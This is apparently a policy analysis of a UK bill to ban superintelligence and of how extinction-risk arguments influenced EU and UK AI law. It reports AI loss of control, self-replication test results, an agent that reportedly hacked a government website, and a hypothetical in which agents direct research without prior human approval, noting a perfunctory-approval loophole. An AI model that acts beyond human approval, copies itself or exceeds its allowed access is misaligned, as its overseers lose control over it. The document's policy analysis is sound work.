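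The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI had published the text by 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September. An MP can introduce a bill with only a title and a short summary, as Parallel Parliament explains, and Parliament does not appear to have published a full text by early December. The draft is therefore the best guide to what the bill would do. Its definition of superintelligence matches, almost word for word, the one that Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quoted in late September.

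### The ban on developing superintelligence

Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally working to develop superintelligence or make it easier to develop. A developer can also commit the offence through recklessness, which means either giving too little thought to a substantial risk that its work could lead to superintelligence, or carrying on when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

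Prosecutors would not have to prove that a company wanted to build superintelligence. Deliberately making a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking, would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If the skill improved by accident, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk. A company that had ignored official precautions connected with that risk would then count as reckless unless it produced evidence to the contrary.

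A company accused of intentional development could not defend itself by showing that it hoped to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code or was pursuing other research. When judging recklessness, the court would disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligent system after its creation, such as a sandbox.

The draft does not exempt universities or small firms. The bans also bind the Crown, so they cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and AISI. Anyone who takes part in a company's offence is treated as having committed it. Employees have a defence only if they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Even a junior engineer who knew what the project involved could not use that defence.

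### Restrictions on precursors

The draft covers the three kinds of precursor to superintelligence. It requires monitoring of computing capacity and precautions against improving dangerous skills, and it bans the automation of AI research.

The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers of computing capacity, giving reasons. Each designated supplier would have to record who uses its chips, how much they use and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. It would also report its total capacity and its largest customers' shares of it. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks must report suspected money laundering. The draft sets no limit on the compute a developer may use.

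The Home Secretary would set the precautions that developers must take against dangerous skills in their models. These would have to include filtering training data and ensuring that training does not reward such skills. Developers would also have to watch for improvements in one skill that carry over to another, such as from programming to hacking. The Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment before making these rules, covering the threats, the reasons for expecting each precaution to work and the evidence that the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would review the assessment at least every six months.

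The ban on automated research applies when AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it decides or strongly influences the aims or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved those aims or methods before each material stage. Developers can therefore use AI heavily if people approve the work in advance.

These restrictions would have no effect until the Home Secretary listed the precursors in secondary legislation. The draft requires the list to include compute, four skills and automated research, but sets no deadline for making it. Although the Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, a slow or unwilling minister could leave much of it with no effect.

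Parliament would have little say over the details. The required precautions would become law unless MPs or peers objected. Parliament would, however, have to approve any additions to the lists of skills and banned research, and the Home Secretary would need its approval to remove a supplier from the register.

### Inspections and orders to stop

The draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems without a court warrant. They could also bar the company from watching or recording the tests. The EU's AI Office can likewise test a model unobserved, but it has no similar power to enter a developer's premises to investigate a model.

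The Home Secretary could also stop work in two ways, neither of which requires a conviction:

- A *suspension notice* halts an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.
- An *emergency direction* applies if a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The company need not have done anything wrong.

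An emergency direction lasts at most six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. A suspension notice lasts as long as it specifies, with no maximum, and its grounds need not include the evidence. A minister who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have good reason to choose a suspension notice.

The draft gives companies no right of appeal against either order. They could still ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. But judges rarely replace a minister's assessment of national security with their own, so a company that merely disagreed about the danger would probably lose. A right of appeal to a tribunal with technical experts would let companies contest that assessment without delaying an urgent order.

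### Offences and penalties

| Offence or failure | Maximum penalty in the draft |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or helping to, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence | The same |
| Intentionally automating AI research | The same |
| Concealing information | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
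| Obstructing an inspector or ignoring an order to stop | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Ignoring the required precautions | A fine that ministers would set |
| Failing to monitor or report computing capacity | A civil penalty; no amount given |

Under the bill, a company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, compared with £300 million under the AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover. If the offence continued, the court could add about £1.4 million a day. The maximum sentence for developing biological weapons in Britain is life imprisonment. A similar American bill to ban superintelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

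After a conviction for one of the most serious offences, the court would have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. The draft makes no exception for hardware that belongs to someone else, so, read literally, it could make a data centre lose its chips because of what a customer did with them.

Ministers would have six months from Royal Assent to set up protection for whistleblowers and reduced liability for companies that report their own accidents. The offences would apply after three months, so for up to three months a company could be prosecuted for an accident with no scheme in place to encourage reporting.

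The draft also contains mistakes. The provision setting the penalty for ignoring precautions refers to clause 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the threat assessment, instead of the offence in clause 13(9). MPs could easily correct this in committee, but if they don't, the company's lawyers could argue that the offence has no penalty.

### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

The Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and ways to put pressure on countries that stay out. Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would be less restrictive, since his four principles do not prohibit any kind of AI.

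The draft would require at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and an annual report to Parliament. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating objectives. These duties could keep the subject on the agenda even under a minister with little interest in it, though British law cannot make other governments agree.

The Home Secretary would also have to plan for somebody developing superintelligence anyway, in Britain or abroad. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police and the continuity of essential services, and officials would have to rehearse them every six months. This may be one of the most useful duties in the draft, because much of the preparation would also help in an ordinary large-scale cyber attack.

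### A training run planned by AI

Suppose the bill has become law and the Home Secretary has listed the precursors. The Leeds company plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented chips in a British data centre. For four months beforehand, 500 AI agents will propose training methods, test them and choose the best. Five engineers will review the results every Friday.

The company does not need a licence for the run, whatever its size. If the data centre is a designated supplier, it must record the company's identity, the amount of computing and the stated purpose.

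The draft fairly clearly prohibits the research, because the agents choose the methods and the engineers see those choices only afterwards, so nobody approves them in advance. The company and the managers who set up the project would be committing an offence that carries a life sentence, even if the resulting model was mediocre.

The company could change the plan so that an engineer approves each stage before it starts. But the draft does not say whether a stage means a month's work or a single experiment. If the agents produced 400 proposals and one engineer approved them all in an afternoon, the company might technically comply. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines dangerous skills, but it has no such wording for research. Adding that wording for research would close the loophole.

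Now suppose the training goes ahead with proper approval. It is meant to make the model better at programming, but the model also succeeds in 15 of 50 test attacks on computer networks, up from 8 in 50. Whether this is a "material" improvement depends on expert opinion. The Home Secretary can set thresholds, but they count only as evidence. If the improvement is material, the court presumes a substantial risk and asks whether the company acted reasonably. That would depend largely on precautions that ministers have not yet written.

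The Home Secretary could suspend the project before the training run began, without waiting for a court, if the agents' early work suggested that the company was likely to break the law. The Home Secretary would also need to believe that the project created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. That risk would be open to dispute if the company was well behind the leading developers.

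### Progress in Parliament

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

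The signatories came from several parties but made up only about 5% of the members of the two Houses. ControlAI's broader call for binding regulation has more than 125 supporters in Parliament, which suggests that regulation is more popular than a ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo reported that the government was exploring narrower national security measures.

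The second reading was due on Friday 13 November. That day's list in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) begins with four other private members' bills. MPs usually run out of time before the end of such lists, and a single objection can then postpone any bill they have not reached. This happened to a series of bills in one sitting in July 2025, according to a record on Westminster Brief. Nobody appears to have reported a debate or vote on the superintelligence bill, so MPs probably postponed it.

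Sobel's bill is unlikely to progress because it is not a *ballot bill*, one whose sponsor has won priority in a draw. According to Parallel Parliament, often only ballot bills have a chance to progress.

### Can a law ban something that does not exist?

In January 2026 the government told the Lords that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). If experts cannot agree on how to recognise superintelligence, a company can hardly know that it is about to build a prohibited system.

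Supporters of early legislation point to embryo research. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a peer repeated Baroness Harding's point about the Warnock committee, which advised the government on fertility treatment in the 1980s. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive for that long. The limit is a good precedent for legislating before a technology arrives, but it is easier to apply than a rule that depends on whether a model's hacking has improved materially, which two experts could easily disagree about.

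The restrictions on precursors answer the objection better. A prosecutor could show that a company had deliberately trained a model to hack, or had let agents run its research, without proving that superintelligence is possible. The ban on deploying and operating superintelligence remains much harder to enforce, because it requires proof that a system could defeat the British authorities.

### What can a ban in one country achieve?

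The draft does not apply to activities entirely outside the UK. The ban would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but most other leading developers do their research in the United States and China. If only the UK passed such a law, companies could move the prohibited work abroad.

According to Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. His condition supports the case for an international agreement, but it also suggests that he would not want his company to stop alone.

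ControlAI and Sobel accept that a British ban would only be a first step. Hunt argues that rival powers have a shared interest in taking the next step, because each could lose control of its own military systems. The history of biological weapons gives this strategy some support. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and countries agreed a treaty banning them in 1972. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly continuing a large weapons programme. The draft is therefore right to insist on inspections. Britain would have less influence than the United States had in 1969, because it would be giving up a much smaller share of the world's capacity.

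### Would the bill stop useful research?

Sobel argued in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) for regulating "the most advanced systems" so that companies turn away from uncontrollable superintelligence. The draft reaches much further because it has no minimum for compute, company size or overall ability. A university group with a small model would face the same offences as Google. Only the burden of the required precautions has to be proportionate to the risk.

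The objection is strongest for cyber security. Suppose a British firm trains a model to break into banks' networks, with the banks' permission, so that the banks can repair the flaws it finds. The firm is deliberately improving the model's ability to gain unauthorised access, and good intentions are not a defence under the draft. The firm's engineers could face life imprisonment for work that protects bank customers. AISI could have the same problem if it trained a model further to find out how dangerous the model might become.

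British law on biological weapons avoids this problem by allowing work for protective and other peaceful purposes. The superintelligence bill could do the same by letting a regulator license defensive research under strict security. Some companies would try to label ordinary development as defensive, but inspectors could check for this, and the risk of abuse does not justify treating every security researcher as a potential criminal.

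Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a related complaint about the American bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. The complaint applies less to the British draft, which would punish improvements in dangerous skills but not the ordinary use of a model that already has them. The Home Secretary could still restrict an existing model with an emergency direction.

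### Would regulation or a slower pace work better?

Dario Amodei's principles for legislation include testing, independent evaluation and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK. Under such a system, companies could keep building more capable models as long as safety work kept up. Regulators would learn from each model, and the public would still get the medical and economic benefits of better AI.

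Supporters of a ban can reply that this approach works only if somebody is willing to stop development. Each new model could pass its tests while bringing superintelligence closer, and Hunt argues that every company feels compelled to speed ahead because its competitors do. Amodei also runs one of those companies, Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in rules that let development continue.

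This is a good argument for giving a regulator the power to stop development, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, since AISI remains highly uncertain about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK. Hunt supports a pause until scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The draft contains no such condition, so the ban would continue until Parliament repealed it, even if the science changed.

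Parliament could adopt the most practical powers in the draft without the ban. Inspections, emergency directions and a register of large computing customers would all be useful against a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, whether or not superintelligence is possible. Emergency directions come closest to the targeted national security measures that ministers are exploring, although the government would need to add a proper right of appeal.

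## What part have extinction-risk arguments played in Brussels and Westminster?

Warnings of human extinction have helped to make loss of control over AI a political issue in Brussels and Westminster, but neither the EU nor the UK has passed a law whose stated purpose is to prevent extinction. The EU had started work on rules for general-purpose models before the best-known warnings appeared, so the warnings probably did more to shape the AI Act's list of risks than to decide whether the Act would cover those models. In the UK, campaigners argue for a new law mainly by citing the risk of extinction, while ministers mostly avoided the word "extinction" until the end of 2026.

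Some politicians give the risk of extinction as the reason for a law. Others list loss of control alongside dangers such as discrimination and cyber attacks. Increasingly, politicians present uncontrollable AI as a threat to national security or to *sovereignty*, a country's ability to run its own affairs without depending on others.

### The EU's first steps

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for high-risk systems, but it had no rules for general-purpose models.

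National governments soon noticed the gap. Slovenia, then chairing the Council's meetings, proposed a first provision on general-purpose AI in November 2021. France proposed duties for developers of such AI in 2022, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December that year. The text was already complete when OpenAI released ChatGPT six days earlier, so neither ChatGPT nor the warnings of 2023 can explain why the EU began this work. The Future of Life Institute, which has long worried about extinction, had lobbied since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. Fear of extinction may therefore have had some influence that does not appear in the texts.

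ChatGPT mattered more to the European Parliament than extinction-risk arguments did, because it made powerful AI models familiar to MEPs and their voters while Parliament was still writing its position on the AI Act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Twelve MEPs working on the Act replied in April that they shared some of these concerns but found parts of the letter alarmist, and they promised rules for very powerful AI.

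Parliament's committees approved duties for the developers of such models on 11 May, before the best-known warning came out on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that warning, a single sentence signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

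The duties that Parliament approved referred to risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but not to the risk of losing control of AI, which was the main fear expressed in the March letter. The letter may still have led MEPs to act faster.

### The same sentence in Brussels and London

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 and urged it to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. No other EU leader has come closer to giving extinction as the reason for a law. But the Commission had proposed the Act two years earlier for other reasons, and she used the warning to speed up its adoption.

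Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the same sentence on 26 October. He concluded that Britain should not rush to regulate, and announced a model-testing institute, which became AISI. The statement does not address whether a politician who accepts that extinction is possible should legislate or gather more evidence first.

In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias, privacy and copyright. The last was the "existential challenge", which the committee discussed as a matter of national security.

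### The dispute of November 2023

Two months after von der Leyen's speech, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Two promising developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules, and the governments feared that strict duties would leave Europe dependent on American models. Their opposition suggests that the extinction warning had not persuaded the leaders of the EU's three largest economies.

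OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and he returned within days. This gave supporters of binding rules another argument, which did not depend on any view about extinction. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said the episode showed why Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements.

Parliament and Council reached their compromise on 8 December, limiting the safety duties to developers of the most capable models. Parliament got binding rules, and the Council got a 10²⁵ threshold that was probably above anything a European company had trained. Writers, musicians and publishers lobbied separately over copyright, and their concerns largely led to two of the four duties that apply to every provider, the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

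### Where the wording of Recital 110 came from

The final Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110 of its preamble. The recital lists possible systemic risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves". Neither phrase was in the Commission's proposal or in Parliament's position of June 2023.

Both phrases appear almost word for word in international documents from autumn 2023. The phrase about control is in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at Sunak's summit on 1 November. The phrase about copies is in a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of wealthy democracies published on 30 October. The recital attributes its list to "international approaches".

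The extinction warnings therefore seem to have reached the Act indirectly. They helped persuade Sunak to hold a summit on extreme risks, which produced a declaration. A few weeks later, EU negotiators borrowed some of the declaration's wording for the Act. Britain still has no law of its own on frontier models.

The borrowed text is much milder than the warnings. The largest harm Recital 110 describes is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and the Act never mentions human extinction. The recital also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It creates no duties, but it helps the Commission and the courts decide which risks a provider must assess under Article 55.

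### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The drafters of the Code of Practice had to decide which of the risks listed in Recital 110 every signatory would have to assess. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, led one of the drafting groups. The first draft, in November 2024, listed loss of control and large-scale discrimination together. The third, in March 2025, kept loss of control on the compulsory list but moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies only had to consider.

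Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that this narrowed what they had agreed. They wanted assessments of the risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be compulsory too. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the text neglected the right to reliable information. The final Code kept the division.

This is the best evidence that concern about extreme risks changed an EU document, because addressing one danger stayed compulsory while addressing discrimination, a more familiar danger, did not. The difference also has a legal explanation. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a large one. That justifies some difference in treatment, but Recital 110 explicitly mentions discrimination, so the MEPs had good grounds for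 their complaint.

The Code also treats loss of control partly as a security problem, since its rules on breaches and insider threats cover AI models too. Engineers can follow these rules whatever they think about extinction risk.

### Brussels after the break-ins

The break-in at Hugging Face became public shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested that regulators could start with cyber risks, but warned them not to ignore loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

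When the Commission did respond, its spokesman's warnings in September and Henna Virkkunen's remarks in November were mainly about compliance. The Act's scientific panel discussed loss of control in October, but as a technical subject for supervision.

The Commission has little reason to talk about extinction, because it already has the power to act against a model that escapes its developer's control. To use that power, officials need to show that a company broke a rule, and a claim about extinction would not help them do so. British campaigners have more reason to make the argument, because they are still trying to persuade Parliament to pass such a rule.

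### ControlAI's campaign in Westminster

ControlAI gives extinction as the reason for its proposed ban. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that swarms of autonomous systems could outcompete humanity and overpower governments. He writes that slowing development would do nothing about that threat.

However, the definition of superintelligence in the bill his organisation drafted, as quoted by Mondaq, depends on serious damage to British security and does not mention extinction. Before introducing the bill, Alex Sobel used both arguments in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He cited experts' warnings of extinction, but asked the government to treat superintelligence as "a national security priority". He called such a system "a threat actor in its own right", using a term that security officials normally apply to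 hostile states and criminal groups.

A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, argues that true sovereignty over AI requires humanity to stay in control of it, and that a ban on superintelligence would achieve this.

This change of language has practical advantages. Security departments already have budgets and legal powers, and an MP who finds extinction far-fetched can still worry about an attack on the power grid. But the change also makes the campaign's support harder to interpret. Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians, very roughly 9% of the two Houses, who recognise superintelligence as a global and national security threat and want binding regulation. The count does not show how many of them expect extinction or would vote for a ban.

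ControlAI's influence on what parliamentarians say is easier to trace. The group helped write Lord Fairfax's speech in the Lords on 8 January 2026, and another peer thanked its advisers that day for their briefings. It also worked on the "kill switch" amendment, which Sobel proposed before the July break-ins became public, so the campaigners had texts ready when the break-ins created demand for legislation.

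PauseAI UK took a similar approach. It helped to organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, and the next month sent MPs evidence about the security of essential services. It told them that severe risks from future AI motivated its work, but based its proposals on failures that could affect a hospital or power company. It also cited AISI tests in which models' success rate on tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

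### The Commons debate of 10 December 2025

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened that debate by promising to cover "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). He praised AI's contribution to medicine, then described scams, job losses and data centres' electricity use. Finally, he quoted the 2023 extinction statement and several leading researchers, and asked for an AI bill. The debate shows how hard it is to keep MPs talking about extinction, even when the opening speaker wants to discuss it.

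Twelve backbenchers made speeches after him, and most talked about harms their constituents already face, such as unsafe chatbots, sexual deepfakes, fraud, biased software and the unpaid use of novels as training data. Only Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, called for a ban on superintelligence. He wanted it to be global and to last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and under democratic control.

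Two opposition MPs objected. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, argued that most of the harms in the debate were old ones that AI made quicker and easier to cause, so Parliament should regulate how people use the technology. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, argued against restraint on national security grounds. He thought it naive to expect hostile states to observe international protocols, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities "at speed".

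Kanishka Narayan, replying for the government, did not mention extinction or superintelligence. He said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, and promoted a fund of almost £500 million for building AI in Britain.

### The Lords in January 2026

Lord Fairfax asked ministers on 8 January to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. He said that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Only three of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister, including Fairfax, used the word "extinction", and all three relied on the 2023 statement. Most of the others accepted that AI might escape control but asked for broader regulation, according to Parallel Parliament.

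Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, described a different way people could lose control. She argued that Britain would become dependent on foreign systems it could neither inspect nor leave "long before any dramatic accident or attack". She asked for stronger powers for AISI, and for the state to buy technology in ways that build British capability. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said MI5's recent warning about autonomous AI had not concerned "panic or science fiction scenarios". He mentioned both more research on control and the £500 million for British AI companies.

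On 26 January Lord Hunt asked about plans to regulate superintelligence. He quoted AISI's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI was tracking the relevant capabilities. A peer then asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not published the promised consultation. Baroness Lloyd said only that ministers would keep the House informed.

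A House of Lords Library briefing available to members was more cautious. It said that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The consequences would depend on a system's goals and powers, and some experts think they would be existential if AI gained control of weapons or financial systems.

### How the government's wording changed

In late 2025 ministers answered questions about superintelligence with a standard sentence. They acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but said of both it and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". AGI is AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks. Baroness Lloyd used the sentence on 7 November, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, and it was still in use on 17 December.

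| Date | Who spoke for the government | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2025 | Lloyd and Narayan | "Considerable debate and uncertainty", but a possibility to take seriously |
| 8 January 2026 | Leong | Some experts think AGI could arrive by 2030 |
| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | People still debate "whether it is achievable" |
| 3 February 2026 | Leong | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 |
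| September 2026 | Narayan and Lord Wood | "Significant risk" or "serious risks" from advancing AI; no mention of superintelligence |
| October 2026 | Narayan | Humanity is crossing into "the age of superintelligence" |
| Early December 2026 | Narayan | "Incredibly worried", when asked about extinction |

In January ministers moved away from the standard sentence, and their answers became less consistent. Within eight days they went from doubting that anyone could build superintelligence to telling peers that AI might exceed human abilities in four years (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another peer immediately objected to the second answer, given in February, saying that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Westminster Brief, 2026).

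Ministers were no more precise about loss of control. In February an MP asked how the government defined it and whether all departments used the same definition. Narayan gave no definition in the answer of 5 March, according to Parallel Parliament, but said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that a research fund of up to £27 million was supporting work on it. Seven months later the government put "loss of oversight or control" into its clause for the cyber security bill without clearly explaining what the phrase covered.

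Ministers first responded to the summer's incidents by talking about security. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs on 7 September that AI could threaten public safety and national security if it advanced faster than methods of control. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving agents. He also said that existing good practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the break-ins, which made them sound like ordinary engineering failures. On 28 September Lord Wood answered a question about the dangers of superintelligence without using the word "superintelligence", according to the UK Parliament website.

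The clearest break came in October, when Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. This may have been rhetoric rather than a technical judgement. The rest of his speech was largely about cyber defence, and his main evidence was an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website.

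### Warnings from Anthropic and a letter from Darren Jones

Two people at Anthropic made the extinction argument more prominent in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to Mondaq. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that even the developers of superintelligence think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to Miotti.

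Miotti gives Coxon much of the credit for what followed, pointing out that more than 70 parliamentarians called for a ban three days after his warning. The dates suggest that Coxon played a smaller role. The parliamentarians' call also came three days after Sobel introduced his bill, which he had announced during the summer. Coxon's warning may have attracted signatures and publicity, but it cannot have prompted the bill.

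Soon afterwards, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter to the Prime Minister and the OECD asking for the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". He argued that governments must step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine. If they are, the danger needs attention, and if they are not, companies are frightening the public to promote their products. This argument is useful to an MP who cannot judge the science.

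Coxon later told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, possibly including AI "worms" that copy themselves between computers, according to IBTimes UK. Ministers can act more easily on hacking than on extinction risk because they have an agency and a bill that deal with hacking.

### AISI's letter of November 2026

On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. The warning had more authority than a campaign group could have given it, because de Zoete and Burnikell direct AISI, the body ministers had relied on for two years whenever Parliament asked about superintelligence.

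The letter said that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. In the passage that Andy Burnham read to MPs, AISI said that AI could outrun people's ability to control it, "with potentially significant consequences for harm". That phrase could describe anything from a serious cyber attack to a global catastrophe, and AISI said it was highly uncertain.

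Burnham was similarly careful. He warned of a "tipping point" into significant harm, but said that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He mentioned the letter alongside a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, linking a forecast about future systems to that week's hacking news.

Narayan went further a few days later, when a radio interviewer asked whether he agreed with an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He then spoke about Britain's dependence on foreign companies and said that in the long run the country could reduce the risks only by building AI at home. Lord Fairfax had asked ministers eleven months earlier to acknowledge the threat publicly, and Narayan's answer appears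 to be the closest any of them has come.

### Where each version of the argument leads

| Use of the argument | Brussels | Westminster |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason for a law | Von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement and urges quick adoption of the AI Act | Miotti calls for a ban because superintelligence could cause extinction |
| One risk in a list | Recital 110 includes control and self-replication along with bias and disinformation | The Commons science committee puts the "existential challenge" last of twelve |
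| National security or sovereignty | The Code treats a model that copies itself out as a cybersecurity breach | The superintelligence bill defines its target by damage to UK security |

Extinction-risk arguments have had the most legal effect through the EU's list of risks, which includes loss of control and helps determine what providers must assess. Versions of these arguments based on national security have influenced British policy, including the AI clause in the cyber security bill and the programme for responding to agent incidents. Security arguments can also support faster development, as Spencer's speech showed.

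Sovereignty has been a poor argument for regulation. France and Germany used it in 2023 to oppose binding rules, and British ministers, when asked about control, have described their investment in domestic companies. A British developer could lose control of a model as easily as an American developer could. Domestic ownership would help mainly by giving British courts and inspectors easier access to the company.

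### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have made this complaint since the first open letter. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two colleagues, replied in March 2023 that hypothetical dangers distracted from the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told the BBC that extinction was unlikely and discrimination was a more pressing concern. Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement three months later.

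In Britain, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained before the Bletchley summit that it left out people already affected by AI. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the most direct criticism in its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*. It considered warnings of a threat to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In a speech on 8 January 2026, Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said there was a great deal of hype about AGI and discussed what happens to services that rely on AI when the power fails.

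These critics' strongest evidence is that in February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious security risks. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained in the December debate that this pushed bias, discrimination and freedom of expression aside. The Code of Practice's treatment of discrimination also supports the critics' case.

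The legislative record supports them much less. Most of the EU's Act covers uses of AI, including recruitment and policing. The UK has legislated against sexual deepfakes and has no law on superintelligence. The evidence on funding is more mixed, because AISI's annual budget is far larger than the equality regulator's. But the regulator's budget had already been frozen for years by 2023, so that year's warnings cannot have caused the freeze.

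Attention to one danger can also lead to action on another. Mohamed's debate was about AI that could kill people, but it also gave MPs 90 minutes in which they could question a minister about chatbots and deepfakes. The human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, covered both superintelligence and discrimination at work in its September report. Extinction risk and present-day harms compete for parliamentary time and experts, but so far a reluctance to regulate developers at all has held back action on both.

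### What explains British decisions?

The extinction warnings probably had their greatest influence on British policy in 2023. They helped to persuade Sunak to hold the AI Safety Summit and create the AI Safety Institute. A few months later, the government accepted that the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, and Labour then promised such rules in 2024. ChatGPT also contributed, since few voters would have heard of these models without it.

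Extinction-risk arguments had less effect over the next two years. ControlAI gained supporters and prompted speeches throughout 2025 and early 2026, but the UK government produced no bill and kept saying that AI should be regulated at the point of use. The dispute over copyright also helped delay the legislation that campaigners wanted.

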